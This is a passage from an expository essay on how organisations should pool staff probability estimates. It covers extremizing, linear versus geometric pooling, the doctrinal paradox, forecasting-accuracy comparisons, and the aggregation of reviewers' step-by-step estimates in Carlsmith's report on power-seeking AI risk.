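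The combined figure for the four staff answers depends even more on the starting point. If these people had started from 10% and had entirely separate evidence, three would have found strong signs of danger and one mild reassurance, and their combined probability would be 96%. Different starting points can therefore turn the same four answers into 3% or 96%. An organisation that wants to extremize has to ask its staff where they started, and should move the pooled figure away from that starting point rather than from 50%.

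Extremizing has no justification when everyone relies on the same evidence. If four colleagues read the same report and each concludes that the risk is 10%, the group's only evidence is that report, and its figure should be 10%. Extremizing with a power of 1.5 would give 3.6%. Multiplying the odds would give about 0.015%, because multiplication counts the report four times. Dietrich and List therefore recommend geometric pooling where people have the same information but interpret it differently, and multiplication where the information is private. Most groups are between these two cases. Colleagues who have been through a Delphi exercise or a long meeting have told one another most of what they know, so better discussion within an organisation weakens the case for extremizing afterwards.

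If an organisation uses the geometric pool on separate pieces of evidence, the result can understate how strong the evidence is. Pettigrew and Weisberg's *Geometric Pooling* gives the example of two people estimating how often a coin lands heads. One sees 70 heads in 100 flips, and the other sees 30 heads in 100 different flips. If they pool their opinions about the coin's bias geometrically, they get the opinion they would hold after seeing 50 heads in 100 flips, although together they have seen 100 heads in 200. The pooled opinion is centred in the right place but is only half as strong as it should be. Averaging does worse here, because it leaves them thinking that the coin's bias is probably near 30% or near 70%, when their combined data make both unlikely.

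Baccelli and Stewart argue that geometric pooling can recover the group's total evidence exactly. This works if each person reports a probability for every possible sequence of coin flips, but it would be easier for them to say which flips they saw. In an office, too, it is usually simpler to circulate the evidence than to reconstruct it from people's probabilities.

Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, measured how much money a simulated gambler loses by using the wrong formula to pool two sources' probabilities. The gambler splits each stake between two outcomes according to the pooled probability. When the sources had separate evidence, multiplying the odds was exactly right, and a gambler who averaged instead would have had about 1/478 as much money after 100 bets. In another simulation, only one of the two reports applied, as when a question about "Cambridge"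 could mean the English city or the American one. Averaging was then exactly right, and multiplying the odds lost about as much as averaging had in the first simulation. The difference between the average and the geometric pool was much smaller in both simulations. With two estimates and probabilities that are not extreme, working out how people's evidence overlaps therefore matters more than choosing between those two formulas.

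### What each rule preserves

Another way to choose a formula is to list the properties it ought to have. An institution might reasonably want three of them.

One criterion is that the pooled figure should preserve agreement. If everybody says 10%, the official figure should be 10%. The average and the median always satisfy this. The geometric pool satisfies it for a single yes-or-no question, but not always when there are more than two outcomes. *Opinion Pooling*, a 2024 survey by Elkin and Pettigrew (Cambridge University Press), describes two forecasters who both put the chance of no rain at 1/2. One gives heavy rain a chance of 1/6 and light rain 1/3, and the other does the reverse. Pooling all three outcomes geometrically raises the chance of no rain from the agreed 50% to about 51.5%.

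With rarer outcomes, the distortion can be much larger. Suppose two colleagues agree that the chance of an existential catastrophe is 10%. One thinks this is 9% extinction and 1% permanent disempowerment, and the other thinks the reverse. The geometric mean for each kind of catastrophe is 3%, and for no catastrophe it is 90%. These add up to 96%, so the colleagues have to scale them up to reach 100%. The total chance of catastrophe then comes out at 6.25%, whereas linear pooling gives 10%. This happens because the geometric mean of two different numbers is always below their average, so the outcomes people disagree about end up with lower probabilities, and scaling up raises the probability of the one they agree about.

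An institution might also want its official chance of catastrophe to be the same whether or not the form lists extinction and disempowerment separately. Linear pooling has this property, but geometric pooling does not. With the geometric pool, the two colleagues would have got 10% from a single question about catastrophe and 6.25% from the longer form. Dietrich and List point out that, without this property, whoever draws up the list of questions can change the answer by adding or removing items. Pooling each outcome separately does not help either. In another example from *Average probabilities, not log odds*, exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25%. Averaging the log odds for each event gives 32.5% three times, which adds up to 97.5%. Rescaling fixes the total, but then the figure for one event depends on whether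 anyone asked about the others. The median does even worse in this example, giving 25% three times, for a total of 75%.

The last property is that the group should get the same result whether it learns something before or after pooling. Suppose the four staff see evidence that is twice as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if not. If they each update and then average, they get 49%. If they average first and then update, they get 52%. The geometric pool gives 46% either way, because doubling everyone's odds doubles the pooled odds. Dietrich and List worry that, without this property, someone could sway the official figure by choosing when to release news. Elkin and Pettigrew describe a company that is liable for an injury if its board thought the injury likely enough. It would be strange if the verdict depended on whether the court pooled the directors' opinions before or after accounting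 for their evidence.

No reasonable rule has all three properties when there are more than two outcomes. Aczél and Wagner (1980) and McConway (1981) proved that only weighted averages then preserve agreement and stay consistent when outcomes are merged. Madansky (1964) had already shown that a weighted average passes the test about learning in every case only if one person has all the weight. An organisation that insists on all three properties therefore has to adopt one person's probabilities. The geometric pool has all three if the organisation will only ever ask one yes-or-no question, but most organisations that study catastrophes eventually want to distinguish between kinds of catastrophe.

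Elkin and Pettigrew think the property about learning is the one to question. In their example, two people with equal expertise disagree about whether a horse called Sugar won yesterday's race, and then learn that she did. Whoever thought she had won now deserves more weight in a forecast of today's race, so pooling again with the old weights should give a different answer. The same reasoning explains the gap between 49% and 52%. Suppose the new evidence had an 80% chance of appearing if a catastrophe is coming and a 40% chance if not. The colleague at 0.06 gave this evidence the lowest probability, so their weight should fall from 25% to just under 20%. With the new weights, the average of the updated answers is 52%, the same as when the group pools first. An organisation that uses averages can therefore avoid the problem by updating its official figure directly, or by changing the weights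 when it polls its staff again.

Both kinds of pooling can also destroy independence. Suppose one colleague puts the chance of an AI catastrophe and the chance of a catastrophic pandemic at 10% each, another puts both at 50%, and both think the two risks are unrelated. The first colleague then puts the chance of both happening at 1% and the second at 25%, which averages to 13%. But the average for each risk alone is 30%, and 30% of 30% is 9%. Elkin and Pettigrew take this seriously because a group that uses both methods at once can be exploited. In their example, a bookmaker offers such a group four bets that pay $1,000 each, and the group loses $52.50 whatever happens. Dietrich and List are less troubled, since people may regard events as unrelated without any insight into what causes them. In the example of the two colleagues, 13% even makes sense, because an outsider who doesn't know which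 colleague to trust should take the first catastrophe as a sign that the pessimist was probably right, and should then expect the second one more.

Dietrich and List conclude that linear pooling is justifiable as a fair representation of what people think, but not as the best use of their evidence. An organisation can therefore justify reporting that its staff's average estimate is 35%, but it needs a further argument to call 35% its own best estimate. According to Elkin and Pettigrew, the only method they examine that has every property on their list is to keep everyone's probabilities as a set, which doesn't produce a single number.

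### Which rule forecasts best

The simplest argument from accuracy favours the average. The Brier score measures a forecast's error as the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. If the catastrophe happens, the four staff will have an average score of 0.452, while their average forecast will score 0.419. If it doesn't happen, the scores will be 0.157 and 0.124. The average forecast is better by 0.032 either way, which is the variance of the four probabilities. So whenever staff disagree, their average forecast will score better than a randomly picked colleague would on average.

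The average forecast need not beat the best colleague, as *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) notes in describing an AI system that makes five separate forecasts for each question. Elkin and Pettigrew prove that no other rule has the same guarantee. The geometric pool of 30% would score 0.489 if the catastrophe happened, which is worse than the typical colleague, and 0.091 if it did not, which is better than the average forecast. Which rule does better in practice therefore depends on how often events happen when people give them such probabilities.

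Elkin and Pettigrew also show that if a group's figures are not a weighted average of its members' figures, there is some alternative that every member expects to be more accurate. This is a good reason for a group to reject the 6.25% in the extinction example. It does not rule out 30% or 22% for the four staff, because any number between 6% and 50% is a weighted average of their answers for some choice of weights. It rules out only figures outside that range, such as the 3.3% that comes from multiplying the odds.

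*Combining Multiple Probability Predictions Using a Simple Logit Model* (Satopää et al., 2014) is the best-known test on real forecasts. It used about 1,300 forecasters and 69 geopolitical questions. The geometric pool had a better Brier score than the average or the median, and an extremized version had the best score. In an older experiment closer to the situation of a small team, Seaver (1978) had 11 groups of four people answer 100 trivia questions. The average and the geometric pool did about equally well, but individual answers lay between 5% and 95%, where the two formulas usually give similar results.

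A larger comparison used 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where volunteers make forecasts. Half the questions had at least 78 forecasters. The table gives the unweighted results, along with the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. Lower is better for both.

| Rule | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric pool | 0.130 | 0.409 |
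| Geometric pool, odds to the power 2.5 | 0.131 | 0.430 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.417 |
| Linear pool | 0.138 | 0.438 |

The geometric pool did best on both measures, by a small margin. Giving more weight to recent forecasts improved its Brier score to 0.116, a larger gain than switching from the average to the geometric pool. On a later set of 330 questions, with this weighting, the three basic rules had nearly equal scores of 0.090 for the geometric pool, 0.091 for the median and 0.094 for the average.

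Extremizing did not help on Metaculus, at least with a power as high as 2.5. One likely reason is that the forecasters there had become better calibrated, so there was less underconfidence to correct. Forecasters on a public site can also read one another's comments, which leaves them with less private evidence than people working alone. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, by Baron and colleagues (2014), had justified extremizing on the grounds that people hold different information and that a scale from 0 to 1 compresses their forecasts towards the middle. Neither reason implies that every group should use the same power. An organisation could choose a power by testing which one would have worked best on its own past forecasts. Open Philanthropy's hundreds of scored predictions about grants might be enough for this, though a power that suits predictions about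 whether a grantee hires on time might not suit predictions about human extinction.

Since 2025, many of the new tests have used AI forecasters, which can answer thousands of questions cheaply. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested whether two weaker forecasters could together match the strongest one. They used 70 AI forecasters from the benchmark ForecastBench, divided into 16 overlapping comparisons with more than 1,000 shared questions each. They combined forecasts by weighted average, with weights learned from separate questions with known answers. In 11 of the 16 comparisons, at least one weaker pair matched or beat the strongest forecaster, and in all 16 some pair came within 5% of its Brier score. However, each comparison had about 70 candidate pairs, and picking a successful pair in advance is harder than finding one afterward. Adding more forecasters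 to a pair did not consistently help.

Peng and colleagues report that Douven (2026) compared ways of pooling forecasts from 15 language models. Formulas fitted by computer to past results outperformed both the individual models and the classical rules. Aitchison and colleagues (2026) found that the most advanced models tend to make similar forecasts, so a somewhat weaker model that makes different mistakes can add more to the group. If this is true of people, an organisation should value a colleague like the one who answered 0.06, even if that colleague is no better at forecasting than the rest. The AIA Forecaster (Alur and colleagues, 2025) works more like a well-run meeting than a formula, in that an AI supervisor reconciles conflicting forecasts before a statistical adjustment is made.

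Learned weights require past questions with known answers, and there are none for existential catastrophes. The older comparisons are also little help with very small probabilities. Seaver's participants stayed above 5%, and the Metaculus comparison used whole percentages from 1% to 99%, so it could not include a forecast of one in 10,000. Even with suitable data, the Brier score would barely distinguish between small probabilities. If a type of event happens 1% of the time, a person who always says 5% scores worse than one who says 1% by only 0.0016 per question, a fifth of the small gap between the average and the geometric pool on Metaculus. The evidence modestly favors the geometric pool for ordinary questions, but it is almost no help in deciding whether a risk that divides experts is nearer to 5% or to 1%.

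### Two experts who say 10% and 0.1%

The choice between the two pools matters most when people disagree about a small probability. If one expert puts a danger at 10% and another puts it at 0.1%, the average is 5.05% and the geometric pool is about 1%. Suppose a precaution costs $10 million and would prevent $500 million of damage if the danger is real. The expected benefit is about $25 million using the average, so the funder should buy the precaution, but about $5 million using the geometric pool, so the funder should not.

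Real disagreements can be this large. The two sides in the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week collaboration finished at 0.12% and 20%. The average is about 10%, and the geometric pool is 1.7%.

Those who favour averaging point out that expected benefits are proportional to probabilities. If the funder thinks each expert is equally likely to be right, the precaution is as likely to be worth $50 million as $0.5 million. Its expected benefit is then $25.25 million, the same as the average probability implies.

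The geometric pool is also alarmingly sensitive to very low estimates. If the sceptical expert's estimate drops from 0.1% to one in a billion, the average hardly moves, but the geometric pool falls to about 0.001%, and the precaution would not be worth buying even if it prevented a thousand times as much damage. An estimate of exactly zero brings the pool to zero, whatever the other expert knows and however much is at stake. According to *Average probabilities, not log odds*, the funder should care more about the possibility that the worried expert has already considered the reasons for a low number and has good grounds to reject them, because that possibility has much larger consequences.

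The argument against averaging is that it discards what the better-informed person knows. Suppose the sceptical expert has inside information. Moving from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 would require evidence about ten times as strong, yet the average would fall only from 5.05% to 5.005%, while the geometric pool would fall from 1.04% to 0.33%. One reader of the essay replied with the example of a lottery in which nine people say a ticket has a 1 in 100 million chance of winning and a tenth person says 1 in 10. The average is about 1 in 100, which would make the ticket a very good investment.

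Another reader answered that the tenth person is sometimes right. Suppose the question is whether, within a year, you will catch a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine people look at the length of the sequence and estimate 1 in 100 million. The tenth looks it up, finds that every known variant of the Covid virus contains it, and estimates 1 in 10. The numbers are the same as in the lottery example, but here the group should listen to the outlier, so no formula that uses only the numbers can distinguish the two cases.

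In a simulation from the same discussion, averaging the log odds did better. The experts all follow the same stream of news, but each stops reading at a random time. Those who read longest tend to have the most extreme forecasts and the best ones, so a rule that gives extreme forecasts more influence has an advantage. Extremizing the result would be a mistake, though, because the person who read longest already knows everything the others do. Disagreements about AI risk probably don't resemble this, since sceptics and worried experts mostly have access to the same papers, and it isn't obvious that the people with the lowest numbers have read further.

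Each rule is also sensitive to a different kind of outlier. In a group of four, one person who says 50% keeps the average at 12.5% or higher, however low the others go. With the geometric pool, one person can push the figure as close to zero as they like. If the colleague who answered 0.06 had said one in a million, the pooled figure for the four Open Philanthropy staff would have been 2.6% instead of 30%, even with the other three answers unchanged. If people know how their employer will use the answers, someone who wants the organisation to act could overstate the probability under averaging, and someone who wants to prevent action could understate it under the geometric pool.

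The median is much harder to manipulate in this way, but it can be unstable when a group is split into two nearly equal camps. If 11 people say 0.12% and ten say 20%, the median is 0.12%. If one of the 11 switches to 20%, the median jumps to 20%.

People who say 50% because they have no idea also distort the average. The system in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* enters 50% whenever one of its five attempts fails. If the other four say 95%, the failed attempt lowers the average by nine percentage points, but the geometric pool by only about four. Similarly, if four colleagues say 5% and a fifth, with no idea, says 50%, the average is 14% and the geometric pool is just under 9%. An organisation should let people abstain if they have given the question little thought, as was the case for one of the two who answered 0.5, rather than rely on a formula to limit the distortion.

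Much of the dispute is about why the experts disagree. Averaging is exactly right when their estimates depend on rival assumptions, only one of which is true, and nobody knows which. This may describe AI risk fairly well, since Field's survey suggested that experts are divided between two views of what advanced AI will be. The geometric pool is more natural when the experts have all taken each other's arguments into account and still differ only in judgement. Real disagreements involve some of both. Someone who thinks AI will probably remain a tool may already have raised their estimate to allow for the possibility that they are wrong, and averaging it with a pessimist's estimate then counts that possibility twice.

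If the estimates do come from rival pictures, the funder can weight each picture by how likely it is to be right, rather than giving each half the weight because there are two experts. With estimates of 10% and 0.1%, the weighted average exceeds the 2% threshold if the worried expert's picture has a better than 19% chance of being right. Whether it does is still a hard question, but staff can argue about it directly, and the answer doesn't change if another sceptic joins the meeting.

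Averaging probabilities can also go wrong when the quantity that matters is not proportional to them. Suppose the two experts are estimating the chance of an existential catastrophe per year, and the funder wants to know humanity's expected survival time. If the risk never changes, a yearly chance of 10% implies about 10 years, and 0.1% implies about 1,000. If the experts are equally likely to be right, the expected survival time is 505 years. But the average probability of 5.05% implies only about 20 years, and the geometric pool implies about 96. To get 505 years from a single yearly probability, the funder would have to use 0.198%, which is far below both pooled probabilities. A single figure also leaves out that each year without a catastrophe is evidence for the lower estimate. In a case like this, the funder should do the calculation separately for each expert and combine the results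 at the end.

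## Combining the steps of an argument

Many organisations split a catastrophe into steps, such as a dangerous technology arriving and then causing a disaster, and ask staff for the probability of each step rather than the overall probability. This helps to show where people disagree, but the organisation must then choose whether to pool the answers to each step and multiply the results, or multiply each person's answers first and pool the products.

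Suppose one colleague gives a technology a 90% chance of arriving and, if it arrives, a 10% chance of causing a disaster, for an overall risk of 9%. Another gives 20% and 80%, for an overall risk of 16%. Their overall estimates average 12.5%. Averaging each step first gives 55% and 45%, which multiply to about 25%, although neither colleague puts the risk above 16%.

The extra risk comes from mixing the two people's answers. Multiplying the averages gives the same result as pairing each arrival estimate with each disaster estimate and averaging the four products, which are 9%, 16%, 2% and 72%. The 72% combines one colleague's confidence that the technology will arrive with the other's high estimate of disaster if it does, and neither colleague holds both views. Geometric pooling doesn't help much, since it gives 24% when applied to each step and 12% when applied to the two people's conclusions.

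Pooling by step can also give too low a figure. If one colleague had answered 90% and 80% and the other 20% and 10%, their average conclusion would be 37%, but the averages for each step would still multiply to 25%. This happens when the same people are worried about every step. The figure is too high when people who worry about one step are relaxed about the other.

The one good reason to combine answers from different people is that they may be experts on different steps. If the first colleague is an expert on the technology and the second on its dangers, 72% may be the best-informed figure available, even though neither believes it. The organisation should then use each expert's answer for their own step, rather than average both answers to both steps.

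### The doctrinal paradox

The same problem arises with yes-or-no votes. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager noticed it in courts with several judges. A defendant is liable for breach of contract only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. Most of the judges may think the contract was valid, and most may think the defendant broke its terms, while only a minority thinks both and would find the defendant liable. This is the doctrinal paradox. Three members of staff could end up in the same position:

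| | The technology will arrive | Nobody will be able to control it | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects what follows from them.

Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that changing the voting rule won't solve this. Their theorem covers any group of two or more people who judge at least two logically independent propositions, the conjunction of those propositions, and the negations of all of these. No method of turning the members' judgements into group judgements can meet all four of these conditions:

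- It works for every combination of complete and consistent individual judgements.
- It treats all members alike.
- It decides each proposition only from the members' judgements on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.
- The group's judgements are always complete and consistent.

The table is enough to prove this for three people. Two of them accept that the technology will arrive, two accept that nobody will be able to control it, and two accept that these two claims won't both be true. A method that meets the second and third conditions has to treat the three statements alike, because each has two supporters. But the group would contradict itself whether it accepted or rejected all three.

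So the group has to give up at least one of the four conditions. It can vote on the premises and derive the conclusion, but then it predicts a catastrophe that two of its three members don't expect. It can vote only on the conclusion, but then it has no agreed reasons for its answer. Or it can drop the requirement to treat members alike, but if it keeps the other three conditions, one person's judgements always become the group's.

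### Giving reasons as well as a number

If an organisation averages its staff's probabilities for every proposition, including the proposition that both steps happen, the averages are always consistent with one another, whereas the results of votes can be inconsistent. In the first example, the group would give the technology a 55% chance of arriving and a 12.5% chance of arriving and causing a disaster, so the chance of disaster if it arrives would be 12.5 / 55, or about 23%.

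That 23% is also a weighted average of the colleagues' answers of 10% and 80%. Each answer is weighted in proportion to how likely that colleague thought the technology was to arrive, so the colleague who said 90% gets 82% of the weight and the one who said 20% gets 18%. Elkin and Pettigrew recommend this reweighting when a group learns something new, in this case that the technology has arrived.

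An organisation that has to explain its number should therefore publish 55%, 23% and 12.5%. If it publishes the simple averages of 55% and 45% next to a total of 12.5%, any reader who multiplies them will think the organisation has made a mistake. If it publishes a total of 25% instead, the figures multiply correctly, but none of its staff will be able to defend the total.

The paradox returns if the organisation then turns its probabilities into plain statements. Suppose it asserts whatever it considers more likely than not. If it gives each of two independent steps a 60% chance, it will assert that each will happen but deny that both will, because the chance of both is only 36%. Keeping the numbers in the explanation is safer.

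### Carlsmith's six steps

Joseph Carlsmith, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, made the best-known argument of this kind about AI in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He divided the route to an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had happened. The argument concerns highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand how power over people would help them carry those plans out.

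Open Philanthropy also collected reviews of the report. Twelve of the reviews are public, and nine of those include a number for every step. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later put the same questions to a group of superforecasters.

| Step | Carlsmith | Average of nine reviewers | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 62% | 80% |
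| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 67% | 90% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 52% | 58% |
| Some seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 58% | 25% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 53% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 84% | 40% |
| **All six steps multiplied** | **5.1%** | **5.6%** | **0.2%** |
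| **Conclusions pooled instead** | – | **11.2%** | **1%** |

Carlsmith thought the total should perhaps be a percentage point or two higher, to allow for catastrophes that don't fit all six steps. He also warned readers not to rely heavily on the total. When he tried low and high values for the steps, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. By May 2022 he had raised the total to over 10%, but the report still gives the old numbers for the steps, so readers can't tell which steps he had come to think more likely.

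In *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the post that introduced his report, Carlsmith wrote that the report reflected his personal views, not the "institutional views" of Open Philanthropy. This avoids the paradox, because a person's argument can support their own estimate, but it leaves open what the funder believed.

The reviewers' overall estimates ranged from 0.00002%, from the philosopher David Thorstad, to more than 77%, from Nate Soares of MIRI. The odds implied by these estimates differ by a factor of more than 15 million. Thorstad's estimate is so low mainly because of two steps. He gave a 0.1% chance that safe systems would be much harder to build, and a 0.5% chance that the damage would grow until it disempowered humanity.

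Some reviewers reached the same total for opposite reasons. David Wallace and an anonymous software engineer both put the overall risk at 2%. Wallace gave only a 10% chance that the systems would become feasible, but a 95% chance of large-scale damage if the earlier steps came true, while the engineer gave 90% and 10%. An organisation that recorded only their totals would have missed this disagreement. If it had instead averaged their answers at each step and multiplied the averages, it would have got 7.7% for the first five steps (Wallace didn't answer the last), more than twice what either of them believed. The average of their conclusions over those steps is about 2.5%.

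Across all nine reviewers, pooling by step has the opposite effect and lowers the estimate, because reviewers who worried about one step usually worried about most of the others. Multiplying each reviewer's steps first and then averaging the results gives 11.2%, twice what the averaged steps give. Medians reverse the direction again, giving 9.6% when taken for each step and 3.5% when taken for the reviewers' conclusions. For the superforecasters, the median overall estimate was about five times the product of their medians for the steps. An organisation should therefore record each person's answers together, since nobody can work out the individual conclusions from a list of averages.

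### Whether long arguments understate risk

Soares was one of several reviewers who thought the six-step format itself had pushed Carlsmith's estimate down. People who want to seem reasonable tend to avoid extreme probabilities. If they give each step about 50%, six steps produce a total of about 1.6% and three steps produce about 12.5%, whatever the subject. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares pointed out that Carlsmith's 5% lies between these totals, and worried that it was mostly a product of the method.

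When estimating the odds of a later step, people may also fail to assume fully that the earlier steps have happened. If the first few steps of a prediction come true, whoever made it was probably right about something important, so the later steps should seem much more likely than they do today. A catastrophe could also happen without one of the steps.

Carlsmith had listed all three problems in the report. He accepted that his total was a lower bound, but doubted that the scenarios it left out made up more than half of the risk. He also replied that some predictions do require many things to happen. Someone who predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you should have to multiply the probabilities of those events. If people judge the conclusion as a whole, they may overlook how much it requires.

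As a check, Carlsmith reduced the argument to three steps, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is only weak evidence that the number of steps made no difference, because he was already used to thinking in six steps and had tried to keep his answers consistent. He also restated the argument in terms of survival, which gave about 95%. Soares objected that this did not address the bias, because humanity survives in this version if any one step fails, so moderate answers make survival look likely. One could equally argue that survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, an easy technical problem and a competent research community. Probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% for these would put the chance of survival at 22.5%. Carlsmith answered that humanity might survive without all three. Critics similarly object that a catastrophe could happen without all six of his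 steps.

Judging by the reviewers' numbers, the bias is real but doesn't explain most of the disagreement. Soares's quick answers gave 77% in three steps and 69% in six, and Soares thought the true figure was higher than either. Another reviewer, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave step probabilities that multiply to 44% but an overall estimate of 65%. These differences are substantial but small compared with the gap between either reviewer and Carlsmith. An organisation can check for the bias by asking people for a direct estimate as well as the step probabilities. Anyone whose two answers don't match should reconcile them before the organisation pools the results.

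### Bates's low-risk worlds

Alex Bates, whose background is in health economics, argued that the usual estimates are too high because they ignore uncertainty about the steps. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates's entry in the Future Fund's competition, made this case using a survey of 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. The survey adapted Carlsmith's steps to the Future Fund's question, which assumed that AGI would be invented.

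Bates had a computer pick one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiply the answers together, and repeat this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%. Bates concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%, and used the geometric mean of the odds to get a best estimate of 1.6%. When asked directly for the overall risk, the same respondents gave a pooled answer of 23.2%.

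The explanation was that high and low answers don't cancel out when they are multiplied. A single step at 10% does keep the total at or below 10%, whatever the other steps are, but this doesn't lower the average. Suppose each of two steps is equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%. The four possible totals are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Three of them are below 10%, but the average of all four is 25%, the same as 50% times 50%.

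The 1.6% is also inconsistent with Bates's own results. About 5% of the simulated worlds had a risk of 50% or more. If the simulation gives the chances of living in each kind of world, these dangerous worlds alone add at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall probability. Someone who bet at odds of 1.6% would therefore expect to lose money. The plain average of the simulated results was about 9.7%, well within the range that the Future Fund did not consider a major change.

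Choosing each answer from a random person also breaks up combinations of views that belong together. Bates acknowledged that the method was "incredibly brittle" if the steps were correlated. Randomly mixing the answers of Carlsmith's nine reviewers, for example, would give an average of 5.6%, half the average of their actual conclusions. At least one of Thorstad's two very low answers would appear in about 21% of the random combinations and bring every one of those below 0.5%, although only one reviewer in nine gave any answer that low. Many of the low-risk worlds in such a simulation may therefore result from the mixing.

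Bates makes a good broader point that an average can hide a difference worth investigating. If the risk is either 1% or 50%, depending on whether people can contain a misbehaving AI, a funder might plan very differently for each and should be willing to pay to find out which is true. Until the funder knows, the average is still the right probability for a bet.

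## Publishing a range

An organisation that doesn't want to choose a pooling formula can publish a range instead. None of the four Open Philanthropy staff would object to "6% to 50%", since it includes all their answers. But a range can mean several things, and readers will probably guess wrong unless the organisation says which one it means.

### What a range can mean

The organisation could report the lowest and highest answers, 6% to 50%, or the middle half, which leaves out the top and bottom quarters. With only four people, the middle half is a bit arbitrary, because one common method of calculating it gives 20.5% to 50% and another gives 28% to 50%.

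A range can also describe how unsure one person is about their own estimate. Carlsmith's estimate of the risk from power-seeking AI, for example, moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. This uncertainty is separate from disagreement, since four colleagues who all say 30% may each expect to change their minds after another month of research.

People can agree on a best guess even when each of them is very unsure of it, so a range of best guesses can understate their uncertainty. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees for the year by which they saw a 50% chance of AGI. The middle half of the 59 published answers ran from 2031 to 2036. In an online discussion of the results, one reader thought this understated the uncertainty and pointed to two forecasters' predictions for superintelligence, AI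 far more capable than any human. The middle 80% of Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast ran from 2027 to 2195, and the middle 80% of Eli Lifland's ran from 2028 to 2165. Another reader replied that the ranges weren't comparable, because each forecast describes one person's beliefs while the survey compares many people's central guesses. The forecasts were also for a different event. Even so, anyone who read "2031 to 2036" as the years when AGI will almost certainly arrive would be much too confident.

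A range may instead summarise the opinions of outside experts, in which case it depends heavily on whom the organisation counts as an expert. Or it may be an imprecise probability, which represents an opinion as a set of probabilities rather than a single number. An organisation that says "6% to 50%" in this sense has no single best estimate, even internally.

### What happens as more people answer

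The range from lowest to highest answer can widen but never narrow as more people are added. If colleagues are like random draws from a large population with varied views, a fifth person has a two-in-five chance of giving the lowest or highest answer so far. The range from *n* people covers on average (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1) of the population, which is 60% for four people and 97% for 59. A large organisation will therefore tend to look more divided than a small one, even if views vary equally in both.

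The lowest and highest answers determine this range, however many people respond. If 57 of 59 people changed their answers to 20%, the published figures would stay the same as long as the two people with the lowest and highest answers did not change theirs.

The middle half doesn't keep widening in this way. With a few dozen people it stabilizes and one eccentric answer hardly moves it, but in a very small group a single answer can shift it a lot. If a fifth colleague at Open Philanthropy had answered 1%, the bottom of the middle half would have dropped from 28% to 6% under the second method of calculation. The middle half also doesn't reveal that some people think the risk is enormous if they make up less than a quarter of the group.

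If the range describes uncertainty about one estimate, new colleagues affect it only through what they know. They may narrow it by bringing evidence or widen it by raising a possibility nobody had considered. If the range is an imprecise probability, their effect depends on how the organisation builds its set of probabilities.

### Keeping everyone's probabilities

Elkin and Pettigrew describe two ways to pool opinions into a set. The group can keep only the probabilities that its members hold, which for the four staff are 6%, 35% and 50%. Or it can add every weighted average of them, which gives every number from 6% to 50%. The philosopher Isaac Levi favoured the larger set. He thought that when people disagree, no compromise is uniquely rational, so the group should suspend judgement between all the possible ones.

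Such a group also bets differently from someone with a single credence, who at any given price would be willing either to buy or to sell. If a ticket pays a dollar when the catastrophe happens, a group whose set runs from 6% to 50% would buy it for at most 6 cents and sell it for no less than 50 cents. At prices in between, the group would neither buy nor sell.

Publishing a range spares the group from choosing weights, and the result is the same whether the group learns something before or after pooling. Suppose again that the staff see evidence that is twice as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't. The range moves from 6–50% to about 11–67%, which is wider in percentage points even though everyone saw the same evidence and agrees on its strength. But every number in the set has gone up, so the organisation can truthfully say that the risk has risen however one weights its staff.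 The statistician Peter Walley recommended sets of probabilities for this sort of check.

The two ends of a range don't fully describe a set of estimates, though. In the previous section, one colleague gave a technology a 90% chance of arriving and a 10% chance of then causing a disaster, while the other gave 20% and 80%. Their ranges for the two steps are 20–90% and 10–80%. Multiplying the low ends and then the high ends gives a range of 2% to 72%, but the colleagues' own conclusions are 9% and 16%. An organisation that publishes ranges for the steps should also publish the range of conclusions.

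A set of probabilities is also hard to evaluate after the fact. The Brier score works for single probabilities, but according to Elkin and Pettigrew, several impossibility results show that no measure for sets can have the property that makes such scores trustworthy. They consider the question open.

The most serious objection is that sets can become too wide to use. Elkin and Pettigrew imagine an expert with poorly supported views who knows the group pools this way and submits a number close to 0 or 1. The group's range might then run from 1% to 99%. An average could give this expert little weight, but a set has no weights to reduce. The group could exclude the expert, but if it keeps excluding people, it may end up with one member's opinion.

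One outlier can also stop a group from deciding. The precaution discussed earlier was worth buying if the danger was above 2%, so all four staff would buy it. If a fifth colleague says 0.1%, the average falls only to 28%, but the set now contains numbers on both sides of 2%, so by itself it no longer supports either choice. The group could adopt a cautious rule and act on the highest probability in the set, but then the most worried member would make every decision, which doesn't respect everyone's views.

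### Open Philanthropy's panel

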